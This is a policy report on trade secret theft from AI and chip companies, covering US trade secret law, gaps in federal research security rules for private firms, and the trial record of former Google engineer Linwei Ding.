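# Trade Secret Theft from AI and Chip Companies as a Route for Technology Leakage

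## What counts as a trade secret in AI, and the claim to be tested

Trade secret theft means taking valuable confidential information from the business that owns it. In the AI and chip industries, that information might be a chip blueprint, the software that runs a data centre or an unpublished method for training a model. The thief is often an insider, an employee or contractor who misuses access the company granted. US prosecutors have charged former engineers at Google, Apple and other technology companies with stealing trade secrets, in several cases while preparing to work for a firm in China. Governments take an interest because the stolen information may help a rival country as well as a rival company.

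The prosecutions contribute to a dispute over US research security rules. These rules attach requirements on disclosure, foreign ties, training and security programmes to federal research funding, and officials wrote them mainly for universities and other recipients of that money. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from companies. Critics therefore argue that the rules miss the companies that hold, and leak, the most valuable know-how. Testing that argument first requires defining "trade secret", which has an exact legal meaning that excludes much of what people loosely call AI secrets.

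### The legal test

Almost any type of information can qualify as a trade secret if it meets certain conditions. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, from formulas and designs to computer code, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, lists three conditions: the information is actually secret, it has economic value because it is secret, and the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

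Information is not a trade secret if the people who could profit from it generally know it or could readily find it out by proper means. The test referred to "the public" until 2016, when Congress changed the wording to match the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). A training technique that the public has never heard of is therefore not a trade secret if engineers at every competing lab already use it. A combination of public facts can still qualify if someone has put them together in a novel way, so a training recipe built from published papers might be a trade secret.

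A trade secret's value may be actual or potential. For instance, a log of failed training runs could count if it would save a competitor the cost of repeating them.

Whether a company's protection of a secret is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Courts have accepted confidentiality agreements, document labels, locked rooms, guards and limiting access to people who need to know. In a case about the tyre maker Goodyear's assembly machines, the company had a fence and a security checkpoint and banned visitors from taking photographs. The appeals court held that a jury could find these measures sufficient. It added that a company need not withhold information from its own employees about machines they need for their work. Prosecutors also do not have to prove that the secret was never disclosed.

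Liability also depends on how someone obtained the information. Theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage are improper means. Reverse engineering (taking apart a product to learn how it works) and independent derivation are lawful, so a rival lab that reaches the same method through its own experiments has not misappropriated a trade secret.

### Two crimes and a civil claim

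The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes. One is theft of trade secrets, under 18 U.S.C. § 1832. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret, meant to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended to harm the owner or knew that the theft would. The secret must also relate to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce. The beneficiary can be the thief, and no foreign state has to be involved. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone profited or that the owner lost money.

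Economic espionage differs from ordinary trade secret theft in who is meant to benefit. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage*, the defendant must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a foreign instrumentality, which is a company, university or other body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs. Prosecutors need not show intent to injure the owner, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as financial. The link to a state is hard to prove, since a private company in Shenzhen is not a foreign instrumentality merely because it is Chinese. In the best-known AI case, a judge in August 2026 threw out seven economic espionage counts against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on this point but let seven theft counts stand, as Reuters reported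 in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a civil claim that the owner of a trade secret can bring in federal court. The U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* gives the owner three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A judge can award damages and forbid use of the secret. In extraordinary circumstances, the judge can also order a seizure without first hearing the other side. But the judge cannot stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

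| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Civil claim (§ 1836) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors | The secret's owner |
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone but the owner | A foreign government, its agent or a foreign instrumentality | Not part of the test |
| Maximum for a person | 10 years in prison per count; fine of $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | 15 years in prison per count; fine of $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater | No prison; damages, plus up to twice that sum again for wilful and malicious conduct |
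| Maximum for an organisation | Fine of $5 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greatest | Fine of $10 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss, whichever is greatest | As for a person |

Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum criminal penalties as completed thefts. The law also applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if an act furthering the offence took place in the United States. An engineer who downloads files in California and then flies to Beijing has committed such an act, though bringing the engineer back for trial may be difficult.

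### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company stores them as a file. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Kimi K3, a model with public weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot used a compressed format, at about half a byte each, that takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes (Digital Trends, *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*). A portable drive can hold that much. Getting the file out of a company's network unnoticed is harder, and Toner called the exfiltration of weights "non-trivial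 but possible".

Anyone who has a model's weights can use the model almost at once, without hiring a research team or paying to train it. A thief still needs compatible software and hardware. For Kimi K3, a user's notes on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, suggest a server with eight of Nvidia's B300-class processors. A company can buy or rent one, but most hobbyists cannot. Serving millions of customers costs far more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that running costs could come to far exceed the training costs a thief avoids, which would make weights less worth stealing. This assumes that training compute levels off while the computing power spent on each use grows a hundredfold. But training compute has kept rising, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

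Model weights receive much attention, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies no confirmed, publicly documented theft of them as of December 2025. Thefts may have occurred without being detected or disclosed.

Training know-how is a looser category, covering unpublished methods, settings and experimental results that make training cheaper or better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that its size varies widely, from a tuning trick that may take a few sentences to a complete training pipeline that may take tens of thousands of lines of code. The same method often exists in source code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it, so a company cannot secure it in one place as it might a weight file. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*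 (2025) judged that the protection of such secrets is likely more neglected than that of weights.

The value of such methods is easier to see in aggregate than one by one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means better methods reduced it by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Much of that progress came from published research, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the figure measures the value of know-how in general, not what secrecy adds. A thief can apply a stolen method to every later model, which is an advantage over stolen weights. But a thief without computing power, data and capable engineers can do little with the method except pass it on, and it loses its value once others discover the same thing.

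Training data sits between the two. It ranges from trillions of words of scraped text to carefully written examples and human ratings of a model's answers. Like a training method, it is useful mainly to someone who can afford a training run.

The designs and software behind AI infrastructure (the chips, machines, networks and control software that train and run large models) are recorded in specifications, internal manuals and code. In the Google case, prosecutors accused Ding of uploading more than 1,000 files and presented evidence at trial about more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. That is small compared with a file of model weights. Some of the material concerned software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, which is of practical use only to an organisation that can obtain that many chips. Material specific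 to Google's own processors would probably need rework for any others.

Chip designs range from written specifications, which an employee could email, to the much larger layout files that a factory uses to make the chip. Toner ranked chip designs as the most sensitive hardware secrets but thought they were of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge plant. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC operates the great majority of those plants, and Stanford HAI found that it makes almost every leading AI chip. Someone who steals a design from an American company therefore still needs a manufacturer that is willing and legally able to make the chip.

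Manufacturing recipes are the ordered steps, materials and machine settings a plant uses to turn a layout into working chips. An advanced process has many hundreds of steps, so a full recipe is a large body of documents, but a single setting that raises the share of usable chips could fit in a photograph of a screen. Using a stolen recipe requires a plant, the right equipment and engineers who can adapt the settings to them, so in practice the user would be another chipmaker.

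Some skill exists only in people, such as judgement about which experiment to run next or a feel for why a training run is going wrong. Most of it is not a trade secret. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, the personal skills, talents and abilities that an employee develops at work belong to the employee, but specific facts that the employee has memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the ordinary test. The Justice Department takes the view that theft by memory can be a crime. However, its manual for prosecutors, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warns that an obvious defence is to claim to have had the same idea independently, and recommends finding physical evidence of copying. Toner observed that researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets between companies and countries in their heads. Some of that movement is illegal and much of it is not, and a court would often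 struggle to tell which.

### Where companies and universities stand

The research group Epoch AI counted 95 notable models in 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that industry alone produced 87 of them, or 91.6%. Academia alone produced one, industry-academia collaborations produced five, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

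Epoch AI picks the notable models in these figures by hand, using criteria that include technical advance, historical importance and citations, so the list is not a complete count and not every model on it is at the frontier. The industry total is also worldwide. US institutions contributed to 50 of the year's notable models and Chinese institutions to 30, so a good part of the know-how held by companies is in companies that American rules were never likely to protect.

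Companies also publish less than they did. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the code that trained them, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Withholding information does not by itself make it a trade secret, but publishing it ends any trade secret protection, so a university group that posts its training code online can no longer claim that code as a trade secret. Academic labs hold some unpublished results, sometimes for months before a paper appears, and some do confidential work for industry. Still, because of the shift towards secrecy, companies hold a larger share of protectable AI know-how than the model counts alone would suggest.

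### Four claims in one

*Lock down the labs*, an online essay from Situational Awareness, warned that American investment in AI would not matter if China could simply steal model weights or key algorithmic secrets. It also criticized the leading labs for comparing their security with that of ordinary technology start-ups. Arguments like this tend to conflate several claims. "AI know-how leaks mainly from companies" contains at least four, and evidence for one may not support the others.

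1. Location: companies hold most of the valuable AI know-how. The counts above support this strongly for finished models and training code. They say less about early-stage ideas, and nothing about chip manufacturing, where the secrets sit largely with firms in Taiwan and a few other places.

2. Point of exit: when know-how escapes, it escapes from companies more often than from universities or government laboratories. Criminal cases and lawsuits are the obvious evidence, though they record only the thefts that somebody noticed and chose to pursue. The means matters as well, since an insider with a laptop, a hacker and a researcher who changes jobs call for different precautions.

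3. National advantage: the loss changes how one country stands relative to another. For that, the recipient needs the chips, plant or engineers to use what it received, and must gain something that it would not soon have found out alone. A theft can ruin a company's lead over its neighbour down the road and make no difference between countries.

4. Reach of the rules: research security rules do not cover the places from which the losses occur.

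Companies' share of leaks depends on how often they lose secrets compared with other institutions, as well as on how many secrets they hold. Suppose companies hold a share *s* of all secrets and lose any given one in a year with probability *c*, while other institutions hold the rest and lose any given one with probability *u*. The companies' expected share of all leaks is then *sc* / (*sc* + (1 − *s*)*u*). If companies hold 90% of the secrets and the two loss rates are equal, companies account for 90% of the leaks. If the other institutions' loss rate is nine times as high, the companies' share drops to 50%, even though they still hold 90% of the secrets. Universities might well have the higher loss rate, since they are open places with many visitors, or companies might, since their secrets are worth more to a thief, and the 91.6% figure does not show which.

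The fourth claim also needs separate treatment because research security rules come with federal research money, so a company that takes none may fall outside them, however valuable its secrets are. These rules are meant to reveal foreign ties before anything is taken. The two federal crimes and the civil claim already cover an AI company's secrets, whoever paid for the research, but they apply mostly after someone has taken the information or is about to.

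## What federal research security rules cover and where they stop

Most US research security rules come from a presidential memorandum of January 2021, White House guidelines of July 2024 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Some of these rules apply only to certain institutions, mainly universities. Others apply to anyone with a significant role in a federal research award, including company employees, so companies are not entirely exempt. The rules do not cover privately funded AI work, as critics point out.

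### The 2021 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (NSPM-33) directs federal agencies to protect government-supported research from interference and exploitation by foreign governments. Its definitions are broad enough to cover companies. "Participants" in American research include researchers at private firms, and government-supported research includes any project that uses federal facilities or involves federal employees, no matter who pays for it.

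The duties are narrower than the definitions. Agencies must collect disclosures from lead researchers and other key personnel who seek or receive federal research money, from people who help allocate that money, and from researchers at federal laboratories. A lead researcher has to report jobs and affiliations, other research support, participation in foreign talent programmes and any appointments, paid or unpaid. An engineer whose employer funds all its own research falls into none of these groups. Agencies may ask more people to disclose, but most of the memorandum's penalties, such as ending a grant or barring someone from future funding, would have little effect on a company that takes no federal research money.

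NSPM-33 also directed agencies to require a research security programme at every research institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support. It did not define "research institution", so the requirement might have covered a company with large enough federal research contracts.

### The 2024 guidelines

*Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024), which Prabhakar issued as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, limits the requirement for a research security program to universities and other higher education institutions, federally funded research and development centres, and nonprofit research institutions. The institution must also receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money, averaged over three years and measured in 2022 dollars. For-profit AI companies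 are not covered, however much federal money they receive.

Agencies may still impose similar requirements on other institutions above the threshold, and the guidelines encourage them to. But the government determines which institutions are above the threshold using surveys of federal support to universities, nonprofits and federally funded centres, so an ordinary company would not be counted.

A covered institution must certify that its programme includes cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and, for staff who work with controlled technology, export control training. NSPM-33 had also listed "insider threat awareness and identification", the item most relevant to the thefts at technology companies, but the 2024 guidelines dropped it as a separate element. *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*, a note for universities by the law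 firm BakerHostetler, still lists it as a training topic. None of the four elements specifically requires an institution to monitor what its staff copy, although a good cybersecurity programme might do so.

### Duties that follow the award

The CHIPS and Science Act instead places its main research security duties on "covered individuals". The U.S. Code defines a covered individual as someone who contributes in a substantive, meaningful way to a project proposed for a federal research award and whom the funding agency designates as covered. The definition does not mention the type of employer.

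The U.S. Code's *Malign foreign talent recruitment program prohibition* requires each covered individual to certify, when applying and every year of the award, that they are not party to a malign foreign talent programme. The university "or other organization" that applies must certify that its covered employees know about the rule and have complied with it. The training requirement uses the same phrase, and covered individuals must have completed research security training within the year before an application. Agencies can also ask the applicant for copies of a covered individual's foreign contracts. If those contracts interfere with or duplicate the funded work, the agency can remove the person or cut off the funding.

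A programme counts as malign only if it meets two conditions. First, it must offer the participant a benefit, anything from cash to an honorific title, in exchange for one of nine listed activities. These include handing over non-public information without permission, recruiting other researchers and agreeing to hide the arrangement from an employer. Second, the sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another that the Secretary of State adds), an entity in one, or a body on certain US government lists.

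The definition is broad for a research funding law. The information can belong to any US entity, whether or not federal money helped to produce it, and the "program" can be a single job. An engineer who gives a company's chip designs to a firm in Beijing in return for a senior post could therefore meet the definition. But the Act's ban on taking part in a malign programme applies only to covered individuals. Its separate ban on all foreign talent programmes, malign or not, applies to the staff of federal research agencies, according to FindLaw's copy of the purpose clause.

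An older disclosure law, 42 U.S.C. § 6605, also applies only to entities that seek or hold federal research awards. Congress passed it in January 2021 as part of the annual defence act. The award can be a grant, contract or cooperative agreement from any agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research. Purchases for an agency's own administrative needs do not count, so selling chatbot subscriptions to a federal office does not create a disclosure duty.

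A federal research award determines who must disclose their research support, but those people must also disclose support for work outside the award. Suppose an AI company wins a Pentagon research contract to make language models harder to hack, and the Pentagon designates six of the company's researchers as covered individuals. Those six must disclose all the support they receive for their research, including foreign money for projects unrelated to the contract. Their colleagues who train the company's commercial model with investors' money don't have to disclose anything.

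An agency can penalise the company for an employee's concealment in only three cases: the company failed to make its certification, it knew about the omission and did not correct it before applying, or the person who hid the information controls or substantially influences the company.

Two federal rules on reporting foreign gifts apply only to higher education institutions. The U.S. Code's *Foreign financial support* (2022) requires the National Science Foundation (NSF) to ask each university it funds for an annual report of support worth $50,000 or more from sources associated with a country of concern. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, an older rule, covers gifts and contracts from any foreign source that total $250,000 or more in a year, and it binds only higher education institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act* (2026).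 A university with NSF funding must therefore tell NSF about a $50,000 gift from a Chinese technology firm, while an AI start-up that takes $50 million from the same firm has nothing to report under either rule.

### How much is in force in late 2026

Even for universities, many of these duties are recent. NSPM-33 gave agencies 12 months, until January 2022, to require research security programmes. But each agency sets its own start date and institutions then have up to 18 months to comply, so BakerHostetler expected certification deadlines to run from mid-2026 into 2027. The CHIPS and Science Act gave agencies until August 2023 to require training. According to the University of Maine's *Training for Research Security*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring it for applications due on or after May 25, 2026, and NASA for proposals from August 5, 2026.

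Other agencies moved sooner. NSF began checking proposals and awards for undisclosed foreign ties in October 2025, according to NDSU's *Federal Implementation of Research Security Policies*. Lehigh University summarizes the Department of Energy's training rule as applying to all the department's research grants and cooperative agreements, so it also covers companies that hold them.

At a House hearing in December 2025, Representative Rich McCormick said universities and research organisations still found the federal guidance "confusing, inconsistent, or incomplete". McKenzie (2025), in *Agencies Report on Research Security Progress*, also reported that NSF's research security office had shrunk from seven people to four. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, was still pressing the White House to fix how agencies share information about research security risks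 (GAO, 2026).

The Pentagon has been more forceful. In January 2026 it announced more spot checks of research awards and a ban on research funding for certain Chinese military-linked companies (Edwards 2026, *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research*). It later ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money (Peck 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). The reviews led to more than 80 termination-related actions, according to an official announcement (*Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer). Some were precautionary and involved partners not on the Pentagon's list of problematic foreign institutions. The response suggests that the threat of losing money changes what universities do, but the number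 of actions does not measure how much technology, if any, had leaked through those partnerships.

Federal money may also reach more companies in future. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) describes a planned shift towards recipients outside universities, including industry consortia. Companies that receive this money would have to follow the disclosure, training and talent programme rules, but they would not have to run a research security programme, because the 2024 guidelines exclude for-profit companies as a category.

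### The nearest rules for companies

Two other sets of rules do apply to businesses. Federal agencies fund research at small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer programmes. Since 2022 the law has required agencies to check applicants for security risks before making an award. The check covers the firm's cybersecurity, patents, employees and foreign ownership, and any foreign financial ties of the firm or its employees.

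This is the closest any research security rule comes to examining a company's workforce. However, the programmes are open only to firms with 500 or fewer employees, which rules out the leading AI companies. Agencies also vary in how they carry out the checks, and Collins (2026) reported a GAO finding that not all of them follow the Small Business Administration's best practices for managing foreign risk.

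Large companies can face conditions if they take CHIPS Act subsidies to build chip factories. The Commerce Department must recover the whole award if a recipient knowingly enters into joint research or technology licensing with a foreign entity of concern, involving technology that the department has told the recipient raises national security concerns. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) counted 49 subsidised projects across 24 companies.

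These limits, often called guardrails, could stop a chipmaker from sharing a process with a Chinese partner. They do little to prevent theft, because a company whose engineer secretly copies its manufacturing recipes has not knowingly entered into joint research with anyone. The guardrails also do not cover a company that only trains models, because the subsidies are for making chips and the equipment and materials used to produce them.

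### One engineer, duty by duty

The table compares two hypothetical engineers at a large AI company in California. Each secretly becomes chief technology officer of a start-up in Beijing while still employed by the company, much as in the Google case. The company pays the first engineer's salary and computing costs from its own revenue and investors' money. The second engineer is also a covered individual on a federal research contract.

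| Duty | Engineer with no federal work | Colleague on a federal research contract |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose foreign posts and research support | No | Yes |
| Certify no part in a malign talent programme | No | Yes |
| Complete research security training | No | Yes |
| Employer runs a certified research security programme | No, because it is a for-profit company | No, for the same reason |
| Employer reports foreign gifts and contracts | No, because it is not a university | No, for the same reason |
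| Small-business due diligence | No, because the company is too large | No, for the same reason |
| CHIPS limits on joint research and licensing | Only if the company takes a factory subsidy, and then only for deals it knowingly makes | The same |

Each duty in the federal research security rules either does not apply to an engineer with no federal work or does not cover trade secret theft. The remaining protections are the employment contract, the company's own security, trade secret laws and, for some technology, export controls.

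The colleague would have to report the Beijing post, which would alert the agency and probably the employer. A dishonest report could lead to removal from the contract, a ban on federal funding and a referral to law enforcement. The Pentagon and NSF check disclosures against public and commercially available information, according to GAO's *Research Security* (2026), and such a check could find a corporate record that names the colleague as an officer. NASA and NIH review a proposal only when someone suspects or reports a problem, so the colleague's chance of being found out would depend a good deal on which agency was paying.

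The colleague might still be able to sign the talent programme certificate truthfully. A job at a Beijing start-up would count as a malign programme only if the start-up offered the salary in exchange for one of the listed activities, such as passing on the employer's files or agreeing to keep the job secret. Simply choosing not to mention the job might not meet that condition. If the start-up were in London and had no link to a country of concern or a listed institution, the job could not count as a malign programme, but the colleague would still have to disclose it.

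### The case for the rules as they are

Officials wrote these rules to expose undisclosed conflicts in publicly funded research. The guidelines distinguish proprietary research from academic research, most of which scientists intend to publish. US policy since the Reagan administration has been to leave such "fundamental research" unrestricted as far as possible, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*. Keeping a result secret achieves little if it will appear in a journal next year. It matters more whether the researcher has promised the same work or working hours to a foreign institution without telling the funding agency.

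Some evidence suggests that improper foreign influence on research is a real problem. GAO reports that NIH received 657 allegations of it between 2017 and November 2024, of which 570 (87%) involved China. These are allegations, and the count began before NSPM-33, so it cannot measure what the current rules have achieved. NIH also funds medical research, so its figures are a poor guide to AI.

Companies already have reasons to protect their secrets and can sue people who take them. This is a fair answer to critics who call the rules badly designed, but a weaker reason to leave companies alone. A company loses sales when a rival gets its technology, but it does not bear all the harm if the theft also weakens the country's position, so it may spend less on security than the government would like. That supports some government role, though not necessarily requiring companies to use disclosure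 forms like those for universities. Such a requirement would also have drawbacks. None of the five agencies that GAO examined had assessed whether its safeguards against discrimination work, and civil society groups say that research security reviews can unfairly target scientists of Chinese or Asian descent.

Defenders can also point out that universities train many of the people who later join AI companies. The law requires training modules suited to undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and NSPM-33 directs the State Department to vet foreign students and researchers who apply for visas. A doctoral student who has learned how talent programmes recruit might recognise a recruitment attempt years later at an AI company. But the certification requirement applies only to people an agency designates as covered, so many students can work on a grant without certifying.

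The disclosure requirement also ends when a researcher leaves federally funded work for a company. NSPM-33 directs agencies to share information about violators with other funding agencies, law enforcement, the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department, but not with private employers. An agency could therefore remove a researcher from a grant for hiding a foreign post, and an AI company could then hire that researcher without hearing about it from the government.

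## The Google case: what Linwei Ding took and what the court found

Linwei Ding worked on Google's own data centres, so his position was much like that of the hypothetical engineer with no federal work. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. Because the case went to trial, the public record details what an insider at a leading AI company took, how the company missed it and who stood to gain.

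### The seven categories of secrets

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop the software that runs its AI data centres, and gave him authorised access to internal documentation about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designs for AI work. Two concern graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company and installs in machines of its own design. The last two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data between machines so that a server's main processor does not have to.

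| Category | What the documents described | What a rival would still need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. TPU internals | The commands the chip obeys, and detailed specifications of its processing units, its memory connection and its links to other chips | A full chip layout and a plant to make the chip |
| 2. TPU chips, machines and systems | How the chips are designed and perform, and how Google combines them into larger systems | TPUs, or a similar chip |
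| 3. TPU software | Designs for software that manages each chip, lets chips communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs | Working code, adapted to the rival's own chips |
| 4. GPU machines and systems | How Google builds machines around GPUs and connects them | A large supply of GPUs |
| 5. GPU software | Designs for software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs | Working code and a large cluster to test it on |
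| 6. SmartNIC chip component | Specifications for a component that moves large amounts of data with little delay | A full chip layout and a plant to make the chip |
| 7. SmartNIC software | Designs for the card's networking software | Working code and a compatible card |

The last column is an inference from the types of document involved. Prosecutors described specifications and design documents but did not list source code, factory layout files or model weights.

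Design documents can still save a rival a lot of work. When thousands of chips share one training job, they constantly exchange results, and a slow connection can leave many idle. The documents recorded how Google had handled such problems, so a capable team could have used them to avoid some failed attempts. Prosecutors told the jury that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

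Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, disagreed. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, he reviewed the 105 documents at issue and found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate all or part of Google's system from them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as useful, since a document might save an experienced team months of design work and still be far from enough to build the system.

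The GPU material was probably the easiest to use outside Google, because other companies can buy GPUs but cannot buy Google's internal designs. Ding and a Chinese business partner discussed acquiring a large number of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips to build a supercomputer. US export restrictions make these chips hard for Chinese companies to obtain, so the partners would have struggled to get enough of them even with perfect instructions.

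A recruiter told Ding that technical staff at one Chinese company thought Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google had developed so much of its infrastructure in-house. The comment was about hiring, not the files Ding took, but anyone trying to apply those files to different equipment would face the same problem.

### How the files left Google

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive account. The first upload, on 21 May 2022, contained 129 files. By July he had uploaded nearly 600, including 55 that prosecutors later alleged were trade secrets, and he kept uploading files at intervals until 2 May 2023.

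Google used software to monitor and log transfers from its network. But Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that copying and pasting had removed information the software relied on, such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. The software therefore treated the file as a PDF of somebody's notes, when it might otherwise have identified it as a confidential chip specification.

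Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and a separate system logged about three trillion data points on employee activity. Ding's transfers were in the records, but nobody had noticed them among so much data.

His lawyers offered an innocent explanation for the notes. Ding had used the application since his first day at Google, for his personal life as well as work, and one note summarised a self-help book. They said he kept the work notes to help him remember what he had done. That could explain why he wrote them on a company laptop, but it explains less well why he converted hundreds of them to PDF and moved them to a personal account. Prosecutors also told the jury that the timing matched his business activities, and that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail.

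### Rongshu and Zhisuan

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies between 2021 and early 2022, without much success. In May 2022, the month of the first upload, he spoke to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that then worked mainly on data security and encryption. In June, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), plus a bonus and shares.

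In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's intranet. Ding replied that it would be better to wait until he was back in China. He added that Google's documents were confidential but that an employee's knowledge was not after they left the job. He was only partly right, because US law can also protect secrets an employee has memorised.

Ding went to China in late October 2022 and stayed for almost five months. While he was there, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he and Yuan turned to a plan for a supercomputer that could train large language models. They called the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing", and sought $5 million to $8 million. In April 2023 they met three large investment firms, none of which invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation before it could judge whether the plan was feasible. Ding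 had uploaded most of the documents by then, so having them was not enough to persuade a technically informed investor.

He left Rongshu in late April and applied on 30 May to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, on behalf of Zhisuan, now his own venture. Prosecutors said he named a Google vice president as a referee, created an email account in that person's name and answered MiraclePlus's request for a call himself. He then downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place.

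MiraclePlus had also asked for a product demonstration. In August, Ding uploaded a video from his work computer to his personal account and made it viewable to anyone with the link. Activity logs recorded a MiraclePlus executive opening it. According to prosecutors, the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. The video was the closest the trial evidence came to showing a transfer of Google's technology. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged trade secret documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

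Ding incorporated Zhisuan in October 2023 and hired only two full-time employees and one part-time employee. At MiraclePlus's investor event in Beijing that November, he said that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of AI chips and that he was one of them. In his slides, he also proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform and adapt it to conditions in China. He still worked at Google, which did not know about either company.

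### What Google noticed first

Google first questioned Ding about a different, much smaller set of files. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected he was planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a Google investigator, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said he was not looking for other work and had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. He signed a statement saying he had searched his accounts and devices and permanently deleted any non-public Google information. Fuller closed the case, but the other account still held more than 1,000 files.

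According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

Ding gave his badge to an intern, who scanned it at his office on 4, 6 and 8 December while he was in China. Google's security system is supposed to raise an alert when an employee's login and badge scan come from different places, but the company did not flag the discrepancy. The intern testified that Ding had not told her about his start-up, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office.

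On 28 December someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing, and it suspended his access within about an hour. Investigators then searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his home the following day, one day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

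### Why the counts differ

News reports give very different figures for what Ding took, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files that prosecutors said he uploaded, as first charged in March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the revised indictment of February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything prosecutors said at trial that he transferred from spring 2022 to spring 2023 |
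| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors alleged contained trade secrets |

The Justice Department appears to have rounded the 2,425 pages to "more than 2,000 pages" in its announcement. Those pages are about a sixth of the 14,000 he transferred, a total that Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* also gives. The total includes much material that prosecutors never claimed was a trade secret.

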